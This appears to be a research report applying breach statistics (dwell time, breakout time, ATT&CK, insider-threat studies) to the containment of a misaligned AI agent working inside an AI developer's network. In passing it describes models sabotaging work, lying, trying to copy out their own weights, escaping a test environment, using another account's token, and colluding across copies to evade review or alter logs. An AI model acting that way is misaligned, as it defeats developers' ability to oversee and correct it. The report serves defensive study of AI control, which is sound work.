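# What research on intruders' movement inside networks implies for containing a misaligned AI model with internal access

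## Intrusions after the first break-in, and models with access inside a lab

The first laptop or server an intruder breaks into usually holds little of value, so the intruder moves on to other machines and accounts in the same organisation. Security researchers call this lateral movement. For more than a decade, incident-response companies, regulators and research bodies have gathered evidence on how long intruders stay, how quickly they spread and what gives them away. Nearly all of this evidence concerns human intruders. But AI developers now run their own models inside their own networks as agents, which are running copies of a model that act over many steps through tools such as a command line. Such an agent has access to accounts, machines and data from the start. If it began to pursue something its developer had not approved, the developer's security staff would face much the same problem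 as they do after a break-in.

### How one break-in unfolded

Capita is a large British outsourcing company whose services include running pension schemes. On 22 March 2023, one of its employees unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, later fined the company £14 million, and the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) outlines what followed the download. The employee's device was a small loss on its own, but it became the foothold, the first machine or account that an intruder controls.

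The intruder then escalated privileges, which means gaining rights beyond those of the account they started with. Within four hours of the download, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, the intruder had access to a domain administrator account. Such an account can add and remove users, change passwords and set the rules for machines across a company's Windows network, which makes lateral movement easy. Capita had done little to hinder that movement. Despite at least three warnings, it had not tiered its administrator accounts, a scheme that stops an account used on ordinary machines from also controlling critical ones. The intruder crossed several parts of the network and, on 29 and 30 March, copied out nearly a terabyte of data, including records on 6.6 million people. In the early hours of 31 March, the intruder deployed ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files so that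 the intruder can demand payment. The ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* reports that the intruder also reset passwords on 59,359 accounts.

Much of this relied on credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that prove an identity to a computer system. The ICO explains that when somebody logs in to a machine on a Windows network, traces stay in that machine's memory, including a scrambled form of the password, and an intruder who controls the machine may be able to reuse them. An administrator who logs in to repair an infected laptop can therefore leave behind what an intruder needs to impersonate them and get into other machines. The Record's *Capita given record £14 million fine over ransomware attack security failings* reports that about 29 hours into the Capita intrusion, the company's security software identified malicious code recovering passwords from browsers.

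Intruders sometimes need only a compromised credential to enter a network. In February 2024, criminals used compromised credentials to log in to a remote-access portal at Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical payments. The portal did not require a second proof of identity. Witty (2024), the chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told the US House of Representatives that the intruders then moved laterally, took data, and deployed ransomware nine days after they got in.

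Software flaws were the most common way in, at 32% of the 2025 intrusions that Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* for Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. But the security company CrowdStrike (2026), which counted detections of intruder activity more generally, found that 82% of that year's involved no malicious software, because the intruders were using valid accounts and approved connections. A software update closes a flaw for good, whereas a stolen credential works until somebody revokes it, and its use looks like ordinary work. Kutscher also describes intruders who took keys and tokens from software suppliers and used them to get into the systems of the suppliers' customers.

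### Dwell time, breakout time and response time

Security companies time intrusions in several ways, and the measures are easy to confuse because they overlap on a single timeline.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | What it tells the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | The intrusion begins | Somebody discovers it | How well detection works |
| Breakout time | The intruder gains initial access | The intruder first moves onto another system | How long the defender has while the damage is confined to one system |
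| Response time | The first alert | The intruder can no longer act | How well containment works |

This report uses Mandiant's definition of dwell time, the time from compromise to detection, and CrowdStrike's definition of breakout time. The term "response" is used more loosely. IBM's annual study of breaches, summarised in SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), counts the time to identify a breach and the time to contain it separately.

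Breakout time describes the intruder's speed, and the other two mostly describe the defender's. If the first alert counts as the discovery, the intruder has free run of the network for the dwell time plus the response time, and the defender holds the intrusion to one machine only when

dwell time + response time < breakout time.

According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), defenders should stop an intrusion while it still involves a single system, because this works far better than recovering later.

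The Capita case shows how much dwell time and response time depend on where the measurement ends. The company's software raised an alert within ten minutes of the download, so the dwell time was ten minutes if the alert counts as the discovery. It was six days if the discovery came on 28 March, when staff noticed suspicious activity and took further devices offline. The alert had only the second-highest priority, and the security team usually had one analyst on a shift. The ICO gives a response time of 58 hours, against Capita's own target of one hour, but it measures to 24 March, when the company isolated the first device. By then the intruder had held an administrator account for two days, and they went on to steal the data the following week. Measured to the point where the intruder could no longer act, the response took more than eight days.

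### ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' behaviour

Defenders share a common vocabulary for the steps between an intruder's foothold and goal. It comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE began in 2013. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes the exercises that led to it. MITRE staff took a working part of their own corporate network and assumed that a break-in had already happened. One team then imitated known intruders while another tried to detect them, and both needed the same list of behaviours. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 entries under nine headings. The October 2026 version for company networks has 227 entries under 15 headings, with 479 subdivisions of those entries, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

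The headings are tactics and the entries are techniques. A tactic is what the intruder wants to achieve at that point, such as Credential Access. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as extracting stored passwords from a machine. At Capita, gaining the administrator account falls under Privilege Escalation, copying out data under Exfiltration, and deploying the ransomware under Impact. The distinction matters because the same action can serve different purposes. ATT&CK lists deleting files to hide an intrusion under a different tactic from deleting files to cripple a company. An analyst can see the deletion in a log but has to infer its purpose.

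MITRE revises the purposes from time to time. Its staff separated collecting data from sending it out of the network, partly because the two happen at different times and a defender can detect them in different places. In April 2026, according to an earlier page of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), they split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which raised the number of tactics from 14 to 15.

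MITRE's editors build ATT&CK largely from published accounts of incidents, which limits its coverage. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of the incidents organisations discover never become public. They also warn against using the catalogue as a checklist of things to raise an alarm about. For example, ATT&CK includes a standard command that displays a machine's network settings because intruders run it, but administrators run it all the time. ATT&CK also lists the use of valid accounts, but a login with a genuine password rarely justifies an alert without further context.

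An entry establishes that intruders have used a technique, and gives examples, but doesn't show how common the technique is or how long it takes. In a separate MITRE project that tried to measure frequency, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense analysed more than a million security events over 26 months. The Center acknowledges considerable limitations: software labelled most of the events without a human check, and the data cover only what somebody detected. A technique that seems to be spreading may therefore simply have become easier to detect.

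The missing speeds matter more here. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity with its Claude models. All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but the catalogue did not distinguish the most dangerous case, an espionage group that had set up Claude to carry out long stretches of its intrusions without human direction. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts rated as medium risk. It differed from them because Claude chained the steps together and decided what to do next, and the version of ATT&CK used in the study had no entry for that. MITRE has since added techniques that involve AI, but a list of steps still does not give the time between them, which may be what changes most when the intruder is automated.

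In these cases, people used a model against someone else's network, and ATT&CK also focuses on outside adversaries. A model working inside its developer's network doesn't need to break in first.

### What a model can touch inside an AI developer

Internal access means the accounts, tools, machines and data that a developer lets a model use inside its own systems. The amount of access varies with the task and the company, but each task requires a minimum. An agent that fixes a bug has to read the source code, change it, run the tests and submit the result, so it needs an account on the code repository and a machine on which it can execute commands. An agent that runs experiments needs more access, because it starts jobs on the company's computing cluster, reads datasets and logs, and may load saved copies of other models. An agent that investigates why a training run failed needs to see nearly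 everything the run used or produced.

Developers also test their models, often on tasks that would be dangerous elsewhere. They run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. The isolation is never total, because instructions have to get in, results have to get out, and many tasks need extra software from outside. Each of these connections gives the model some access, even if nobody thinks of it that way.

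An agent needs an identity to do all this. It may use a service account, which is an account for software rather than for a person, or the account of the employee who started it, in which case the logs can show the employee's name beside the agent's actions. The model therefore begins with valid credentials, which an outside intruder has to steal. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum about models in US government agencies, notes that an insider's access can also include a special understanding of the organisation. A model that has read a company's code and internal documents may have some of that understanding before it does anything wrong.

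Dwell time and breakout time are both measured from the moment an intruder enters the network, but a model with internal access never breaks in. The nearest equivalent is the model's first action outside what the developer authorized. That action may be hard to find in the logs, and it may be even harder to agree on which action counts as the first.

### What counts as a misaligned model

Pistillo and colleagues define misalignment as a departure of a model's goals, and so of its behaviour, from what its developers or deployers intended. For containment, it is useful to define a misaligned model slightly more concretely, as one that pursues something its developer or its instructions did not authorise, whether that is a lasting aim or a single task pursued by forbidden means. One model might aim to keep a copy of itself somewhere safe, work normally for weeks and then use its access to make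 the copy. Another, with no longer-term aim, might be trying only to get a failing test to pass, find that it lacks the rights to a server, and use a colleague's token that it comes across in a configuration file. Both have escalated their privileges, and the two may look identical in the login records for some time. They are likely to differ later, since a model with a lasting aim has a reason to hide and to return, while a reckless one may stop when the task is done.

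Insider-risk law and practice support a definition this broad. The official US definitions that Pistillo and colleagues cite count as an insider anybody whose authorised access can lead to harm, wittingly or unwittingly, so malice is not required. Their memorandum also covers plain mistakes, such as a model disclosing a file by accident. The definition used here leaves out such mistakes, harmful as they can be, because a model that blunders is not pursuing anything unsanctioned and the evidence on intruders is less relevant to it. It also leaves out models that an outsider has hijacked with planted instructions, as happened with legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025, by CrowdStrike's count. In those cases the intruder is human, so the ordinary evidence applies directly.

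How often models behave this way is a separate question. Researchers have seen models covertly reach for restricted tools in experiments, but Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in a test built to provoke it may not recur in ordinary use. The behaviour has also occurred outside such experiments. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models left a controlled testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

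A developer that lets models work on its own systems therefore needs to know how fast a misaligned model could expand its reach, meaning all the machines, accounts and data it could get to from the account it started with. The developer also needs to know which methods of detecting human intruders would work on a model. Many of these methods look for malicious software or a login from an unfamiliar place, and a model using its own account on a company machine might produce neither.

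## Choosing the human intruder to compare the model with

An estimate of how long a misaligned model could go unnoticed has to use data about people, and the result depends on which people are chosen. Kutscher reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. In a set of frauds against US organisations, most of them in finance, the average was almost 32 months. Most of the frauds were committed by employees, who already had most of the access they needed and did better by going slowly, whereas most of the intruders in Mandiant's cases had to break in and look around.

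Security staff call the first group insiders and the second outsiders. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's critical assets. Two kinds of intruder fit neither group neatly. A worker hired under a false identity has authorised access but got it by deception, and someone who hijacks a service account is an outsider using rights the organisation gave to a program.

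| Comparison | Access at the start | Knowledge of the organisation | How many act at once | What might deter them | Record they leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker | None | Little, so they have to explore | One person or a small group | Losing the foothold; arrest, if within reach of the police | Traces of the break-in, unfamiliar logins, exploration |
| Malicious employee | Whatever the job requires, sometimes administrator rights | Systems, colleagues and security routines | Usually one | Dismissal and prosecution | Mostly ordinary actions under a known name, and behaviour that colleagues may notice |
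| Worker hired under a false identity | A genuine account from the first day | Little at first, more with each month in the job | One person, often behind several identities | Exposure and the loss of a salary | Ordinary work, with inconsistencies in documents or location |
| Hijacked service account | Whatever the program could already do | Whatever the account can read | One account, possibly in use from many machines | Losing the credential | Automated activity under a program's name, with changes in timing, source or target |

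Researchers disagree on whether an outsider using a hijacked account counts as an insider. Kutscher lists stolen credentials as a way in from outside, separate from insider threats. The Ponemon Institute, which surveys companies about the cost of insider incidents, counts outsiders with stolen credentials as insiders. Figures for "insiders" from these two sources therefore cover different groups of people.

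### The argument that agents combine both problems

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that AI agents would be as hard to control as insiders and as numerous as outsiders. He began with how large internet companies protect themselves from their users. Facebook, for example, uses automated rules to prevent anything a user types into the box for a new post from revealing a stranger's private messages. Such rules are practical because users need to do only a limited number of things, and necessary because there are too many users for staff to supervise.

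Facebook's engineers are harder to restrict than its users. They have to change the software, and some work on machines that hold users' data, so no fixed rule can block all misuse without also blocking legitimate work. Instead, other engineers review new code before it goes live, and a sensitive command may need several people's approval. This takes a lot of labour, but there are far fewer engineers than users. Engineers also have few chances to find a weakness by trial and error, since anyone caught trying to get round the rules may be fired or arrested.

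Shlegeris reasoned that an agent doing an engineer's work will probably need an engineer's wide access, and that fixed rules won't contain an agent with that access. A company may also run too many agents for its staff to review everything they do, which would weaken the usual protection against insiders. He reported that security staff at AI companies often pictured agents as outsiders working through a small, locked-down set of tools. He suspected they were wrong, but he wasn't certain and thought the question urgently needed settling.

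Several people with experience of corporate IT disagreed. One pointed out that human developers would also work faster with full control of the live servers, yet most companies don't give it to them. An agent that writes code could read the relevant parts of the codebase, test its changes in an isolated environment and submit them for approval, all without access to the live system. Another said that large companies already divide power among their administrators, so that the people who run most of the systems cannot alter the records of their own actions. On this view, no job needs blanket access. An agent could even request permission for each small step, which a human employee would find intolerable.

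Restrictions of this kind slow the work whenever an agent must wait for a person, and one commenter expected companies to choose broad access because it would be cheaper and easier. But companies also have a practical reason to give agents separate roles and permissions. If one developer in a hundred keeps releasing insecure code, the company can dismiss that person and lose 1% of its developers, whereas if a hundred agents run on the same model, any remedy applied to the model affects all of them.

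The objection holds for many individual agents, but it is weaker for jobs that need wide access, such as investigating a failed training run. It also doesn't address the combined access of all the agents in a company. A thousand agents in narrow roles may together reach most of the network, and if they all run the same model, that model has broad access even though no single agent does.

### Apollo's case for treating models as insiders

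Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Apollo Research, reduce the official US definition of insider risk to two conditions, authorised access and actions that can damage national security. They argue that models in government now meet the access condition. Models run on classified military networks, and GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform for AI tools, has more than 1.3 million users. Researchers have also seen models take harmful actions in experiments, such as sabotaging work, lying about what they had done and trying to copy out their own weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).

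Pistillo and colleagues conclude in their memorandum that the insider risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. They note that most rules define an insider as a person or as personnel, so existing programmes may not cover models at all. A model could then be the greater risk because nobody has the job of watching it. They recommend testing models under the conditions of the particular job, monitoring them continuously so that staff can promptly block a harmful action, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past both.

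Similar potential damage from models and human insiders is enough reason to extend insider-risk programmes to models. But calling the two "functionally indistinguishable" is too strong if the aim is to apply statistics on human insiders to models, because those statistics depend on how human insiders behave, how long they take and who notices.

### Evidence from insider cases

The most detailed evidence comes from CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected records of more than 3,000 insider incidents since 2001. Gardner and colleagues explain that the collection includes a case only if a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. The facts are therefore fairly dependable, but the collection omits insiders who were never caught and those whose employers handled the incident privately.

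*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 acts of computer sabotage by insiders in the United States between 1996 and 2002. Researchers from CERT and the US Secret Service read court and investigative records, interviewed investigators and company staff, and traced each incident back from the damage to the moment the insider first thought of it. They found the cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and they warn that unreported cases may look different.

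Their results show that insiders and intruders are hard to separate. When they were hired, 57% of the saboteurs received administrator access and another 33% received other privileged access. By the time of the sabotage, only 43% had any authorised access, mainly because many had left or lost their jobs. In 60% of cases the insider used a compromised account, most often by logging in with someone else's username and password. In nearly all of those cases, the account had not looked suspicious beforehand. One company dismissed a system administrator and immediately disabled his account, but it overlooked his remote access and did not change the password of the main administrator account. He came back after hours and put the system out of action for three days.

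Other people detected far more than security tools did. Before the sabotage, 80% of the insiders had drawn attention for worrying or inappropriate behaviour, such as arguments with colleagues or poor work. In 31% of cases, someone else knew something about the insider's plans or activities. People outside the security staff detected 71% of the incidents, usually after data looked wrong or a system failed. System logs were useful mainly afterwards, when they helped identify the culprit in 70% of cases.

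The 32-month average comes from a later CERT study, *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), which analysed 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders. Most of the victims were banks, insurers and other financial organisations, and the rest included the finance departments of retailers and governments. On average, the insiders had worked for the organisation for more than five years before they started. Audits exposed 41% of the frauds, while software was known to have helped detect only 6%. The 32-month average reflects how fraud works as much as how well organisations detect it, because a person who wants a steady illicit income has good reason to keep each theft inconspicuous. A model that wanted one particular file would not need to spread the theft over years.

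*2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, found that insiders deliberately misusing their access accounted for just under 4% of breaches. Convenience was a motive in 60% of these and a grudge in only 4%. A typical offender sends company files to a personal email account in order to work from home. Among Keeney's saboteurs, 84% wanted revenge at least in part, but that study covered a narrower group, selected because they meant to do harm. Insiders who misuse access for convenience resemble a model that breaks a rule to finish its task.

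The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) is the latest survey of how long companies take to contain insider incidents. Its researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations that had suffered at least one serious incident, and analysed 7,490 incidents. Containment took 67 days on average, down from 81 a year earlier, and only 13% of incidents were contained in less than 30 days. DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider risks, paid for the study. That is a reason to be careful with its estimates that such software saves users millions of dollars and, to a lesser degree, with its other figures.

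The mix of incidents is a bigger problem for applying the 67-day average to a model. Careless employees caused 53% of the incidents, malicious insiders 27% and credential thieves 20%, so the average largely measures how long companies take to clean up after mistakes. Ponemon (2026) notes in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* that malicious insiders are harder to detect than outside hackers because their access may be wider. The overall average does not show how much longer their incidents last.

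### North Korean IT workers

Malicious insiders accounted for 6% of the 2025 intrusions whose entry route Mandiant could identify, up from 5% the year before. Kutscher reports that most of these insiders were North Korean IT workers. They use stolen identities to get remote jobs, often as programmers, and their pay helps fund the North Korean government. The *2026 DBIR* estimates that they have used about 15,000 identities and that each worker uses three to five at a time. That would put the number of workers in the low thousands, though Verizon's analysts stress how uncertain this is.

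The closest human case to a misaligned model in an ordinary job is probably a worker who is hired while hiding their purpose from the employer. The worker passes the employer's tests and receives a legitimate account on the first day, and much of the work may be good. Security staff who look for a break-in won't find one, because the failure happened during hiring. A developer could make a similar mistake if a model performed well in testing and its unsanctioned aim appeared only after deployment. One person may also be behind several seemingly unrelated employees, a parallel with the model that ordinary insider cases lack.

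The median dwell time for these workers was 122 days. Most of their known activity is aimed at collecting wages, and a worker who mainly wants to stay on the payroll gives colleagues little to notice. The *2026 DBIR* could not substantiate suggestions that the workers also open the way for state hacking groups. The figure may be a reasonable guide to how long a model with a hidden aim could go unnoticed while it worked normally, but it is a poor guide to how soon a company would catch it once it began taking credentials and moving between machines.

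### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A model with internal access doesn't need to break in, so filtering malicious emails or closing flaws in public websites won't stop it. Evidence on lateral movement is still useful, because a model with a narrow role has to find another credential or gain more rights before it can do serious damage, as human intruders do. The sabotage cases support this, since most of those insiders also used accounts that were not theirs.

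Many of the familiar warning signs of a human insider are absent when the intruder is an AI agent. Gardner and colleagues list dismissal as the most common source of stress in their cases, with 375 incidents, followed by resignation with 245. The *2026 DBIR* recommends reviewing the recent activity of anybody with sensitive access who resigns or loses their job, and reports that this check has uncovered numerous breaches. An agent has no notice period to trigger such a review. It also doesn't argue with colleagues or arrive late. In Keeney's study, 58% of the sabotage took place outside normal working hours, but agents can work at any hour, so activity at three in the morning is no longer a clue.

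An employer also cannot dismiss or prosecute a model. It is hard to judge from the cases how much this matters, because Keeney and colleagues studied only people who had gone ahead with sabotage. They found that 85% of the saboteurs had not considered how severe the consequences might be, which suggests that the threat of punishment did little to deter them. Employees who decided against sabotage for fear of prison would not be in the sample, so deterrence may prevent far more sabotage than this figure suggests. A developer can withdraw a model from use, but if the whole company depends on it, that costs much more than dismissing one person, and managers may hesitate when the evidence is ambiguous.

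The most serious difference is that many copies of a model run with the same weights. Companies often split a sensitive task between two employees because the two are unlikely to want the same illicit thing. Cummings and colleagues found only one case in which an insider had colluded with another. One reply to Shlegeris argued that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to cheat their employer, but would find it much easier if they shared a brain. If one agent is inclined to use a token it shouldn't have, another copy reviewing its work may be inclined to approve. The *2026 DBIR* also notes that a small group of employees tends to commit a large share of policy violations, so a company can watch that group more closely. Copies of a model differ in their tasks and instructions, but an inclination that comes from training may exist in all of them.

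The shared weights help the defender as well. Evidence about one copy is also evidence about the others, and a successful correction can reach every copy at once. The developer can also halt an agent partway through a task, preserve its files and records, and run the same situation again with one detail changed, which no employer can do with a suspected employee. The records can include every command the agent issued and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. Privacy is also less of an obstacle to monitoring. Gardner and colleagues advise companies to consult their lawyers before monitoring staff, because European law, for example, limits the collection of personal data to what is necessary. An agent has no claim to privacy of this kind, although its logs may contain information about people who do.

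The developer keeps these advantages only if somebody notices a reason to pause the agent and the agent cannot change the records or the controls used to stop it. Organisations already place the second restriction on their human administrators. It is easier to apply to a model that writes application code than to one whose job includes maintaining the logging system.

### Matching the comparison to the job

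A practical way to choose is to list the harm an agent could do with the access it already has. If the list is short, the agent should be compared with an outsider, since it would have to bypass a technical restriction before it became dangerous. Otherwise it should be compared with an insider, and the details of its job determine which kind.

A coding agent with access to part of a repository, whose changes need approval, is most like a remote programmer hired under a false identity. Its login is genuine and most of its work is likely to be useful. Dwell times for North Korean workers give a rough idea of how long a hidden aim might go undetected in such a job. For an agent that merely cuts corners, the comparison is with the cases in the *2026 DBIR* that were motivated by convenience. Breakout time becomes relevant only when the agent uses an account or machine outside its role. Human review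 protects the company, provided the reviewer does not rely entirely on another copy of the same model.

An agent in a sealed test should have almost no useful access, so the outside hacker is the better comparison. The developer can rely heavily on fixed, automated barriers because the test requires only a few connections. Any unauthorised connection beyond the sandbox is comparable to a break-in, which gives defenders a clear starting point for measuring time and makes breakout times relevant. If the agent gets out and finds a working credential, the defender should switch to comparing it with a hijacked service account, because the agent now has rights that the developer intended for something else.

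An agent that maintains infrastructure most resembles a malicious system administrator. It may be able to delete data, create accounts or disable monitoring without gaining further rights, so defenders cannot count on catching it during lateral movement. Keeney's sabotage cases are the most relevant evidence on the harm such access allows, but the warning signs in those cases came from human behaviour, and an AI agent would mostly not show them. The hijacked service account is a more useful comparison for detection. Maintenance programs tend to follow regular patterns, and an agent that stays within a well-defined maintenance role should do the same. A connection to a new destination or an unusual request for a credential may then stand out, even though the account and password are genuine.

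## Reading the statistics on how long intruders stay and how fast they move

Most statistics on human intruders come from annual reviews by companies that investigate break-ins. The 2026 editions cover roughly the same period, yet median dwell time is 14 days in one and three days in another. The medians differ because the companies have different clients and their cases reach them in different ways. The reviews also report several time intervals other than dwell time.

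Kutscher draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant in 2025. CrowdStrike draws on what its analysts saw while tracking some 280 groups of intruders. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 cases from the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the security firm selected from its own work, 84% of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), called the *2026 DBIR* in the previous section, is the broadest collection. It pools more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers.

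| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | The intrusion begins | Somebody discovers it | Median 14 days |
| Sophos | The intrusion begins | Somebody discovers it | Median 3 days |
| CrowdStrike | A criminal gains initial access | The criminal first moves onto another system | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds |
| Sophos | The intruder gains access | The intruder first tries to get into the central directory of accounts | Median 3.4 hours |
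| Unit 42 | Initial compromise | Confirmed data theft | Median 2 days, fastest quarter within 72 minutes |
| Kutscher | One criminal group gains initial access | A second group has access too | Median 22 seconds |
| Verizon | An organisation has a critical flaw to fix | The organisation has fully fixed it | Median 43 days |

The 43 days in the last row is how long organisations took to repair software flaws that intruders were already exploiting elsewhere, up from 32 days a year earlier. Slow repairs matter to a company with a misaligned model on its network because an agent may be able to exploit an unpatched internal server just as an outsider would, but the figure doesn't show how long either would stay.

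### How long intruders stay

Few of Mandiant's cases lasted close to the median of 14 days, which falls between many quick discoveries and many long stays. According to Kutscher, 41.5% of the intrusions were discovered within a week and another 20.1% within a month. A further 26.7% lasted between one and six months, and nearly 12% lasted longer, a very few of them for more than five years.

Dwell time also depends on who discovers the intrusion. Victims found 52% of the intrusions themselves, after a median of 9 days. Outside bodies, such as the police or a security company, reported another 34%, after a median of 25 days. In the remaining 14%, the intruders announced themselves, typically with a ransom note, after a median of 7 days.

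The overall median rose to 11 days in 2024. Kutscher suggests that intruders have become better at evading defences, while Mandiant attributes the rise largely to the number of long espionage operations and North Korean worker cases, which each had a median of 122 days. The breakdown by discoverer fits the second explanation better. The median fell from 10 days to 9 when victims found the intrusion themselves, but rose from 11 days to 25 when an outside body told them. A larger share of long, quiet intrusions can raise the overall median even if every security team works as well as it did the year before.

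Dwell time has fallen greatly over the longer term. In 2011 the median was 416 days, and victims discovered only 6% of intrusions themselves. Dwell time fell because defenders started to look for intruders properly, and probably also because extortion grew, since an extortionist has to reveal the intrusion to get paid. Intruders are unlikely to have become clumsy enough to explain so large a fall.

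The shorter dwell time at Sophos is partly due to its mix of clients. Some pay Sophos to monitor their networks continuously, while others call for help once something has gone wrong. Median dwell time was two days for the monitored clients and five for the others. Monitored clients made up 69% of the cases, so they strongly influence the overall figure. SecurityBrief UK, a trade news site, reported that the median had dropped from four days to two in the previous edition because Sophos had added these clients to its data. Monitoring may not explain the whole gap between the two groups, because companies that pay for it may also be more careful in other ways.

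### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes covers only criminal intrusions, so it leaves out the espionage groups responsible for many of the longest stays. The company describes this as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies that the average fell by about 40%, from about 48 minutes.

Sophos uses percentages differently. It measures how soon intruders try to get into Active Directory, the service that holds the accounts and permissions of a Windows network, and reports that they "sped up" by 70%. The 70% is the fall in the time they took, from the 11 hours that SecurityBrief UK reported to 3.4. That would be an increase in speed of more than 200% by CrowdStrike's method.

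CrowdStrike's figure of 29 minutes is an average, not a median. Some intruders take many hours to break out, and a few such cases pull the average up, so the typical criminal in this group was probably faster. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, which is too short to explore a network by hand, so that intruder had presumably automated the move or knew in advance where to go. In a separate announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) mentions an intrusion in which data began to leave the network within four minutes of initial access.

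Intruders move between machines to get something, and the time to data theft measures how soon they get it. In Unit 42's cases, the median was two days, and the fastest quarter of intrusions took at most 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. Many were much faster, with 22% of all intrusions reaching theft in under an hour. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) nevertheless describes the 72 minutes, under the headline "Attacks Now 4x Faster", as the time that intruders needed "in the fastest cases".

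The fourfold change also concerns a small part of the distribution. The share of intrusions that reached theft within an hour rose by only three percentage points, from 19% in 2024 to 22%. Another 6% of the 2024 cases reached theft over the following three and three-quarter hours. Because so few cases fell in that period, a small shift was enough to move the cutoff for the fastest quarter of intrusions from nearly five hours to little more than one. The statistic is correct, but it does not mean that intruders in general became four times as fast.

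Sophos reports that intruders tried to get into Active Directory, which manages accounts, after 3.4 hours, took data after about 79 hours, and were detected roughly two hours after the theft. The intervals between these figures are only rough, because not every intruder takes every step and each figure therefore covers a different set of cases. Even so, defenders seem to have had about three days between the attempt on Active Directory and the theft, and they typically noticed too late to prevent the theft.

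### The 22-second hand-off

Mandiant's figure of 22 seconds is the time between one criminal group breaking into a network and a second group having access to it. It is easy to mistake for a speed of lateral movement, especially next to CrowdStrike's fastest breakout of 27 seconds.

Some criminals specialise in gaining initial access to many organisations and leave the rest of the attack to others. They used to sell the access on underground markets, and in 2022 the median time to hand-off was more than eight hours. Mandiant explains that they now often work directly with the second group and install its preferred malware or hidden connection during the original infection. For example, an employee might install a fake browser update that opens a route into their laptop for the first group and, seconds later, another for the second. At that point, neither group has moved to another machine.

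The second group can then use its route "on their own timeline", as Mandiant puts it. If it waits a week before moving to a server, the hand-off takes 22 seconds but the breakout takes a week. The fall from eight hours to 22 seconds reflects a new business arrangement between criminals, and is little evidence of how quickly anybody can get through a network.

The change still matters to defenders, because they can no longer count on having hours to clean up a minor infection before anyone more dangerous arrives. In 30% of the ransomware cases that Kutscher reports, the attackers got in through an earlier break-in by another group, twice the share of the year before. An agent inside a developer's network does not need a criminal partner to give it access, so estimates of how fast it would spread should not use the 22 seconds.

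### Which cases the figures leave out

Dwell-time statistics include only intrusions that somebody has discovered. Suppose that eleven companies suffer a break-in, and nine discover the intruder after 1, 2, 4, 9, 14, 20, 60, 122 and 300 days. The median of these nine cases is 14 days, and the mean is 59 days because the two longest cases account for most of the total. The other two companies have had undiscovered intruders for more than 300 days, and neither the median nor the mean includes them.

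The median of all eleven cases is the sixth-longest stay, 20 days, and it will stay at 20 however long the last two intrusions go on. The mean is at least 103 days and rises with every day that the two intruders remain. The median is therefore the more reliable statistic, but it is reliable only if few cases are undiscovered.

The actual distribution in Kutscher shows how many undiscovered cases it would take to matter. Of every 100 discovered intrusions, 61.6 lasted 30 days or less. Suppose that for every 100 of these there are *u* others that nobody has discovered, all of them already more than 30 days old. The median of the whole group then exceeds 30 days when

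(100 + *u*) / 2 > 61.6, or *u* > 23.2.

Nobody knows the ratio of long undiscovered intrusions to discovered ones. One for every four would raise the median stay from two weeks to more than a month. About 77 for every 100 would raise it above six months, if all 77 had lasted longer than that.

Investigators can also date the start of an intrusion too late in the cases they do see, because the earliest evidence may no longer exist. Mandiant describes intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, malicious software that intruders install on network devices where ordinary security tools cannot run. These intrusions lasted 393 days on average, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Sophos found firewalls that kept records for seven days by default, and in some cases for 24 hours. If the first surviving trace dates from the second month of an intrusion, the measured dwell time is at least a month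 too short.

Extortion also shortens dwell time. In the invented example, the intruder found on day 4 could be a ransomware gang that announced itself. If a silent intruder had been there instead and lasted until day 40, the median of the nine discovered cases would be 20 days instead of 14, even though the security teams did nothing differently. According to Mandiant, victims learned of the breach from the intruders in 44% of ransomware cases. Ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's investigations but was involved in 48% of the breaches that Verizon analysed. Two samples with such different shares of extortionists could have very different dwell times even if the defenders were equally good.

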